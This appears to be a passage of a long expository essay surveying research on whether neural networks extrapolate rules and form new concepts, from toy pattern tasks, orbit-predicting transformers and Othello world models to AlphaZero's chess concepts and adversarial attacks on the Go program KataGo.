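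The task used five arbitrary symbols at a time. The first three followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and the network had to complete a second group in the same way. With words in place of the symbols, the answer after "cup fox cup, pen hat" is "pen", and after "cup fox fox, pen hat" it is "hat". The symbols appeared in new combinations, but a network that compares the symbols in different positions can solve every case, whatever the symbols are.

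Li and Webb tested this by changing a network's internal activity at the third word. They subtracted the average activity for the ABA pattern and added the average for ABB, or the reverse. If the network represented the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch. The proportion of answers that switched, which they called the *flip rate*, was 0 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5 per cent with 100 words, and close to 100 per cent from 500 words upwards. With 100 words, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5 to 95 per cent. The networks with 100 words and two patterns still answered ordinary test questions correctly, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

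Li and Webb then tested whether networks would rely on a shortcut. In some training sets, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a network could answer correctly by learning which words belonged to which half, without comparing positions. At test time the researchers swapped the two halves. Networks trained this way on 100 words and two patterns failed the reversed test, while networks with larger vocabularies passed it. This is probably because memorising every word's role is easy with 100 words but hard with 10,000, while comparing positions is equally easy with either.

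The design of the network mattered little in Li and Webb's experiments. They removed several features of the transformer that might help with abstract rules, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. Even a plain network without *attention*, the mechanism transformers use to relate words, reached 100 per cent, though it took about twice as many training steps. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the design was often decisive. The two results are compatible because Li and Webb tested familiar words in new places and never asked for a quantity larger than any in the data. Xu and colleagues also found that varied data helped, as long as the network's parts suited the task.

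The reversed test belongs to grade 2, but the internal result may come closer to grade 3, because the successful networks formed something like the role "whichever word came first", which nothing in the data names. But that role can be defined using only words and positions, and the training task rewarded the networks for finding it. Li and Webb also note that these were small networks on an artificial task, and that they reproduced only part of the mechanism researchers have found in large language models.

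### Laws of motion in video

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested extrapolation and new combinations in the same kind of model. They simulated balls moving at constant speed, colliding or falling, and trained video generators from scratch on videos of these simulations. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video to continue. The training sets contained 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the models had 22 million to 310 million weights.

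For speeds and sizes within the training range, larger models and more data brought the results close to perfect. With constant motion, the error in the ball's speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in a perfect video. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the best model's error was 0.427, more than 35 times as large as within the range, and neither more data nor a larger model helped.

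The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers chose four objects at a time from a set of eight, which gives 70 possible combinations. They trained models on 60 of these and tested them on the other 10. People judged 67 per cent of the generated videos physically implausible when the training set had 600,000 videos, but only 10 per cent when it had 6 million.

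Kang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models copying the nearest case they have seen. After training on fast balls that moved both left and right, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction. If the training videos contained red balls and blue squares, a model might turn a red square into a ball. The models matched cases by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. This is a poor order for mechanics, because colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

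These were small models and simple scenes, but the problem persists in larger models. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the most advanced video models often produce events that break physical laws. A model that produces such videos may still have learned something about those laws. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a signal of physical plausibility can be read from the internal states of video models, even when their own videos violate the same laws. Telling plausible motion from implausible is still a weaker achievement than having a law that predicts motion, and experiments with simulated orbits examine that gap more closely.

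### Does reasoning in steps carry a rule further?

Language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This should help with extrapolation, since a long sum is a series of short ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues that the steps mostly imitate those in the training data. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the type of task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. Performance broke down as the questions moved away from the training distribution.

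One can reply that training a model from scratch on a narrow set of tasks almost guarantees this result. With the same task and design, Li and Webb's networks failed with 100 words and succeeded with more. A failure in a controlled environment may therefore reflect how little variety the environment contained, and it is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the internet. Large models may still have the same problem, though, so it helps to look at what they do when someone gives them the rule.

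In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave language models a written procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time. Each model had to write down every step and then the answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, added five-digit numbers correctly 90 per cent of the time and 35-digit numbers 39 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero.

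Lower accuracy on longer sums does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule, because anybody who adds 35-digit numbers by hand will make mistakes. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate per digit, its 35-digit accuracy should be roughly its five-digit accuracy raised to the seventh power. For Qwen3-32B that is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, not far above the 39 per cent it achieved. For Llama it is 0.82⁷, or about 25 per cent, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

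Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. It often reached the right total in some other way, so even a gentle decline in accuracy is not good evidence that it was following the procedure. Barman and colleagues also found that models trained on addition were almost perfect up to the number of digits in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. Many of the six published remedies they tried extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse.

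### Plus, quus and word problems

Barman and colleagues start from a puzzle in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done so far fits both meanings. The puzzle resembles grue, but Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant plus.

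Barman and colleagues conclude that no finite set of test results can establish that a model has learned a rule, even if some of the questions lie well outside its training data. This seems right, but the same problem arises for people, who have also added only finitely many numbers. Kripke's own answer was that a community corrects its members when they go wrong. Barman and colleagues reply that a model taking a test faces only a fixed list of past judgements, which is a fair point about tests. Their argument is a reason to look at how a model reaches its answers, but a much weaker reason to think that networks in particular cannot follow rules.

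One experiment tests this with 214 school word problems, each paired with a second problem that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one pair, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and a laboratory does something similar with ceramic parts. The model has to write a general formula, here (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to the second problem. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the second problems directly, 91.6 and 90.2 per cent, but they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas.

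The researchers then made the numbers in the second problems much larger, and Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 per cent. The model had written 191 formulas correctly. It got the right answer from 181 of these with the original numbers, but from only 90 with the largest ones. It had found the abstraction and then failed at arithmetic that a calculator could have done. Barman and colleagues count the drop as a failure to follow a rule, but this differs from never finding the rule. Either way, the larger numbers are new instances of a formula the model had already written, and the formula itself is a new combination of familiar operations.

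### Which abstractions reasoning models extend

Solvers get less help in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), because they have to work out the rule themselves from a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then produce the output for a new input. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Every puzzle has three worked examples and ten test inputs. They tested only models whose weights are public, so the results don't show how well the best commercial systems can do.

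The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test inputs right. It did well when the rule depended on position, with 83 per cent for "center" and 73 per cent for "above and below". It did much worse when it had to compare objects or count them, with 40 per cent for "order", 36 per cent for "same or different" and 33 per cent for "count". The "count" score may exaggerate the difficulty of counting, because these puzzles show a count as coloured stripes drawn over the grid, a format the model may rarely have seen.

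The ten test inputs also indicate how reliably a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B got all ten right on 23 per cent of puzzles and at least one right on 93 per cent. If it either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it entirely, it would have got all ten right on about 63 per cent of puzzles and none on the rest. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each input right, it would have got all ten right on only about 1 per cent. It probably had the full rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a partial rule that worked on only some grids.

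A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on the puzzles did much better with more examples. It got all ten inputs right on 2 per cent of puzzles when given three examples of each, and on 58 per cent when given 24. The second score was higher than that of any of the language models, though they were given only three examples. The results again suggest that a network given too few examples learns a rule that just happens to fit them.

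Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. They checked how often its representation of a puzzle was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle without it. Chance would give 50 per cent. In the middle of the network, the figure was 73 per cent when the label was the action required, such as moving or recolouring an object, and 65 per cent when it was the intended concept. Matching the grids for visual similarity hardly changed the result for actions. The model apparently groups puzzles more by the action required than by ideas such as containment. However, this is only a correlation. Unlike Li and Webb, Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed.

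These puzzles belong mostly to grade 2. Internet training data contains many examples of "inside", "count" and "recolour", so only the way a puzzle combines them is new to the model.

### What an answer key leaves out

Most research on generalisation outside the training data tests grades 1 and 2, partly because researchers can mark these automatically. In SCAN, a fixed grammar supplies the right answers, and in the video experiments, a simulator does. In both cases, the rule that produced the training data also produces the answer key. As with the key that marks −3 wrong, a model therefore gets no credit for replacing that rule.

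At grade 4, extending the old rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model learns from everyday examples that velocities add, so that a person who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 20 moves at 21 relative to the ground. Now suppose a spaceship travelling at 0.6 times the speed of light launches a probe forwards at 0.6 times the speed of light relative to itself. A model that extrapolates the rule perfectly will answer that the probe moves at 1.2 times the speed of light. Relativity gives (0.6 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.88 times the speed of light.

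## Does a model that predicts well find the concepts that explain its data?

A model that predicts well often forms concepts that its data never name. But these are the concepts that help with its prediction task, and a scientist might want different ones. Planetary motion is the standard example. In the early 1600s Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so he could predict where a planet would be without a correct account of what kept it on that path. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall. Its strength is

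F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Researchers have tested whether a neural network that sees only the positions of planets gets from ellipses to forces.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The data gave the positions of the star and planets at intervals of either a week or six months, but no masses, velocities or forces. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, so that the model could predict positions the way a language model predicts words. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens.

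The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to output forces. They started with our solar system and gave the model the true force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They should all have pointed at the Sun and grown stronger as the planet came closer.

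Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied *symbolic regression* to its answers for five random samples of solar systems. Symbolic regression searches many possible formulas for a simple one that matches a set of numbers. If the model had learned Newton's law, the search would have found the same formula each time. It found five unrelated ones, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's answers in all five samples.

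### How an inductive bias probe works

Force is only one of the quantities a model might have learned about, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. It examines how a model extends many small sets of examples. The test is easiest to follow in a simpler world they also used, in which a counter starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays where it is. The model sees lists of moves but never the positions. "Right" and "right, right, left", for example, both end at position 2. The probe works as follows:

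1. Give each position a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final position.
3. Record the copy's answers for a large number of other lists.
4. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 copies, then compare their answers.

If the model keeps track of the position, each copy should give the same answer for two lists that end in the same position, whatever the labels were, and often different answers for lists that end in different positions. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, although every move it predicted was legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one step at a time and carries a summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

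The orbit test replaced positions on the line with the relative positions, relative velocities and masses used in Newton's mechanics. The transformer was fine-tuned on labels that were weighted sums of these quantities. It then often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. What it had learned about orbits was apparently not organised in Newton's terms.

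### Why ellipses were enough

These results are good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee Newton's concepts, but weaker evidence that a transformer cannot form them, because it had little need for them to predict this data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, which Kepler's laws describe without error. In terms of Amornbunchornvej's model, adding the concept of force could not have reduced the error any further. Real planets do disturb each other, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's law to work out what was pulling Uranus off its expected path, which they could not have done with ellipses alone.

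A heavy planet follows almost the same path around a star as a light one, because the planet's own mass, m₁, cancels out of its acceleration, F/m₁ = Gm₂/r². The force depends on m₁, but no model could have worked out m₁ from the planet's positions, which contain almost no trace of it.

The researchers partly allowed for this. In the solar-system test they rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the effect of its mass, and in the larger test they supplied two true force values from every system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths. That model did no better on the probe, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force grows with mass and shrinks with distance, as it should, but it shrinks far too fast. Going from r = 10 to r = 20 reduces Newton's force to a quarter of its value, but reduces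 the force in the model's formula to about 1/22,000.

A smaller experiment makes the results harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet at 450 points and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt did not say that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor, yet all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. A model that has a concept can therefore fail this kind of test because it does not recognise that the concept applies.

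### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a transformer to represent gravitational force by making three changes to the set-up.

Liu and colleagues first examined how well the earlier model had learned the order of the bins. Each bin had its own token, and the model's representations of these tokens were random at the start of training, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. To test this, they fit *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, to predict the coordinates. The best probe for a coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. The model had learned the rough layout of space but not the fine detail, so it could not calculate gravity, which depends on accurate distances.

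In experiments with simple waves, they found that the shortfall followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. The researchers avoided the problem by giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.

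With ordinary numbers, small errors built up from step to step, and many predicted planets fell into the star or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the model better at recovering from its own errors. It then predicted more accurately than the best model with bins at every amount of data tested.

Even after both changes, the model mainly represented ellipses. When it could see 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the orbit's long and short axes, and an arrow pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the star, with an R² of about 0.998. R² for the force was about 0.9. When the researchers limited the model to the two most recent positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

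A short calculation shows why two positions have this effect. Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units where G times the star's mass is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. Two successive positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). With no force, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). It actually moves to (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.04 closer to the star in the horizontal direction. This is the acceleration, 1/r² = 1, multiplied by the square of the time step, 0.2² = 0.04. In general, for short steps,

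next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms are easy to compute, so the network only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. This method is less sensitive to noise, and Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate predictions. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's concepts, and the researchers obtained Newton's only in a model that predicted less accurately.

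### Did the researchers supply the concept of force?

Liu and colleagues never told the model about forces, but their knowledge that Newton's laws need only two positions guided their choice of setting. Someone who didn't know those laws would have had little reason to keep a setting that made the predictions worse.

They also gave every star the same mass. In the earlier experiment, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so the model would have needed at least a third position to work out how strongly the star was pulling. They acknowledge that a probe can find only quantities researchers already know to look for. The network did not state a law, and people had to recognise that some of its internal numbers amounted to a force.

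Still, they supplied much less than Xu and colleagues, who gave their networks Newton's formula except for a constant. The assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past holds in much of physics, so a researcher could reasonably try it on data that nobody understands yet. It seems that the design made the concept useful and the model then found it during training. Acceleration is a definable concept (grade 3), because one can calculate it from positions and times.

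A system can instead have an explicit procedure for defining new quantities. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this, working with formulas rather than text. It starts with positions and times from simulated experiments on objects such as balls and springs. It can define a quantity by combining others, for example as a rate of change, or by naming a measurement that is always the same for a given object. If each ball hangs in turn from the same spring, the stretch is fixed for each ball and can serve as its mass. The program then tries its new quantities in formulas for other experiments. In this way it derived Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

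Nobody gave the system a formula for mass or energy, and in that sense the subtitle is right that it has no "prior physical knowledge". But people who knew mechanics chose the experiments, such as a ball hanging from a spring, which isolates mass neatly. They also decided in advance that a number is a good candidate for a concept if it stays fixed for an object. As with the model of counting by Piantadosi and colleagues, the designers supplied the building blocks and the program found a useful way to combine them. Unlike a transformer, the program writes out its definitions, so nobody needs a probe to find them.

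### The board inside an Othello network

Networks that learned the board game Othello had less help. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C4, which were arbitrary symbols to the network. Nothing in the data indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that discs have colours. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that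 began with it, and trained a network on the rest. In testing, that network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

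A flexible probe might compute the board state rather than read it from the network, so the researchers also tested whether the network used the board state to predict moves. They altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked the predicted moves. These nearly always fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

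*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that linear probes do work if they are trained to detect a different concept. The network represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. This concept is more convenient for finding legal moves, and the original researchers had missed it because they were looking for colours.

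A network can represent the board without having a general rule for updating it. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found a collection of narrow rules inside such a network. When a player had just moved to A4 and there were already discs on B4 and C4, one rule pushed the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule did not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it was wrong, as it sometimes was, other rules corrected it.

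On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves, so it may have kept only the information about the board that its task required. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to report which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. The trained model had clearly learned something about the board that it could use for a new task.

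Performance also depends on the test. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the models' moves were illegal when they had to produce one move, but the error rate rose to about 3 to 6 per cent when they had to produce two. Yuan and Søgaard still regard their results as stronger evidence for an internal board than the original experiment provided.

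Balogh and Jelasity (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, 2026) looked more aggressively for failures in chess models. They trained 24 transformers, and those trained on the most data made legal moves at least 99.7 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. They then had each model play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Most of the models made an illegal move in nearly every game. A model trained on 16 million human games was among the most robust, but it still failed in nearly 40 per cent of games that began with familiar openings and 86 per cent of those that began with 60 random moves.

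In many of these failures, a probe could read a board on which the model's move was clearly illegal, so the model had the correct information but did not seem to use it. This appears to contradict the Othello experiment, although Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, and a model might use the board in earlier layers. Their experiment does show that a model can follow the rules in almost every ordinary game without having a version of them that works in all positions.

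### Do capable models converge on the same concepts?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The hypothesis is roughly the opposite of what we might expect if models form whatever concepts their tasks reward, since models with different tasks would then form different concepts. If the hypothesis is true, a capable enough model might arrive at the usual concepts from unusual data.

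To test it, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a lot.

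In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that such scores can rise simply because the networks are bigger. They shuffled which items went together to estimate how high a score would be by chance, then corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

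Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction may remove too much. It addresses the practice of comparing many pairs of layers and keeping the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a lucky match. But Shi and colleagues show that correcting the maximum over layers can make the convergence disappear, so they consider the question still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that the measures differ in what they compare, beyond whether they use neighbours or the whole arrangement.

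What the models are converging on matters more for the question of new concepts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what the models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement on a statistical model would not show that there is a single reality behind it. A vision model and a language model may also agree because people put many of the same concepts into their training data when they took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth naming. Yuan and Søgaard found that their seven models represented the Othello board in very similar ways, but all seven had learned from the same games.

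The orbit experiments are a small counterexample to convergence. Liu and colleagues trained models of almost the same design on the same kind of orbits, and some represented ellipses while others represented forces. The models that represented ellipses predicted better, so if capability means accurate prediction, more capable models would have converged on Kepler's concepts rather than Newton's.

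## What does a system trained only in an artificial world learn?

A system trained only in an artificial world can form concepts that nobody gave it, as long as they help with its task there. Some of its skills may also help it learn other things, such as English, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looked at the start of 2026. Board games are the best place to see new concepts forming. The Othello and orbit networks learned from records produced by others, while AlphaZero produced its own by playing against itself, a clear case of the learning from experience that Silver recommends.

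### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, the result of each finished game and an encoding of the board. The encoding shows which piece stands on which square, the previous positions, and details such as whether a player may still castle. AlphaZero therefore began with more information than the Othello network, which had to work out from arbitrary symbols that there was a board. But AlphaZero saw no human games and received no advice about good play.

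McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the training as a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, together with the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, explores promising moves and replies several moves ahead. It uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and it revises the move probabilities accordingly.
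3. AlphaZero plays both sides of many games in this way and stores the positions.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the revised ones, and its expected result closer to the way the game ended. The updated network then plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a quiet pawn move a probability of 5 per cent, but the search finds that the move wins a rook a few turns later and raises the figure to 70 per cent. Training then moves the network's probability towards 70 per cent. When a similar position comes up again, the network favours the pawn move immediately, so the search can look further ahead. McGrath and colleagues repeated the weight adjustment a million times, with 4,096 positions in each step.

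The loop works out some consequences of the rules of chess, as Finzi and colleagues note, but it adds no information to the rules.

### Chess concepts without chess players

AlphaZero's training ontology includes pieces, squares and wins, but not "king safety" or "material" (the total value of a player's pieces). To find out whether the network had formed such concepts anyway, McGrath and colleagues scored positions from 100,000 human games with hand-written functions. Some of the functions came from an old version of Stockfish that relied on human chess knowledge, and the researchers wrote another 116. They then fitted linear probes to predict each score from the network's internal activity, at every layer and at many stages of training.

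For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so their success on the trained network reflects something it had learned. Accuracy typically stayed low for the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy rose over roughly the first 10 of the 20 layers and then levelled off.

The researchers also tested how much weight the network gave to each type of piece. They approximated its expected result with the formula

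expected result ≈ tanh(w₁P + w₂N + w₃B + w₄R + w₅Q + c)

Here P is the player's lead in pawns, N in knights, B in bishops, R in rooks and Q in queens, and c is a constant. The function tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. The encoding shows every piece, so counting them is easy, but it doesn't indicate that a queen is worth more than a knight. After about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled near chess players' conventional values of 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

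Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, compared successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material. It lost all 100 games against the version from step 32,000, which did not have this weakness. Later versions differed more in how well they judged attacks on the king. The probes showed the same order, with material first and king safety later.

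AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess, though. At the start of training, the network treated White's 20 possible first moves almost equally, and the uncertainty of its choice was 4.32 bits (log₂ 20). By the end, the uncertainty had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice between about seven moves. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the human records come mostly from strong players, while AlphaZero's games include those it played as a beginner.

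Separate training runs also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave a similar probability to the other reply. But the values of the pieces were much the same in the three runs where the researchers measured them. This fits a modest version of the idea that capable models converge. The game largely determines what a queen is worth, so different runs arrive at similar values, while the choice between equally good moves depends on chance differences in training.

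All of these are definable concepts (grade 3), since one could state them in terms of the pieces and rules. The probes tested only for known concepts, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns in the network's later layers.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some of those patterns might be concepts that no chess player has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts without using human labels. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, assuming that the stronger version had recently learned something. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected.

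They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity, a list of weights that one multiplies by the network's internal numbers and adds up. If z⁺ is the activity at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same point in a rejected one, the direction should satisfy

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step. In other words, the preferred plan has more of the concept than the rejected plan throughout. The researchers also ran the test with the inequality reversed, for plans whose purpose is to avoid something. Among the directions that passed, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave out irrelevant parts of the network.

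This produced many candidates, a lot of them useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained this student on examples of the concept, then tested it on new examples. Students trained on these examples improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

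The researchers then tested whether they could reconstruct each remaining direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games or on grandmasters' games. They kept only the directions for which AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. This tests novelty only indirectly, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play.

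Finally, they taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
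|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The main weakness is that the test with grandmasters, unlike the one with student networks, had no comparison group that studied a random selection of AlphaZero's moves. The players may just have learned to look for strange, slow moves of the kind AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think players at this level are less prone to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

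It is also hard to say what the concepts are. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later it gave up its queen, worth 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, worth 6 together. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues say that using them together in such a position was new. That sounds more like a new combination, or at most a definable concept, than a new primitive.

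The value of a queen and the plan that surprised the grandmaster were both new to AlphaZero, so both are P-creative in Boden's sense. The plan is better evidence because the designers cannot have supplied it by accident if they did not know it themselves.

### Superhuman Go programs and the ring

A program can play a game far better than any person and still lack a concept that beginners have. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. This concept follows from the rules and matters in almost every game.

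In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from its own games much as AlphaZero does, with a few hand-built Go features added to its input. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

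The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo failed to save. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent of the time. More search did not fix the problem, apparently because the search relies on the same network to evaluate positions.

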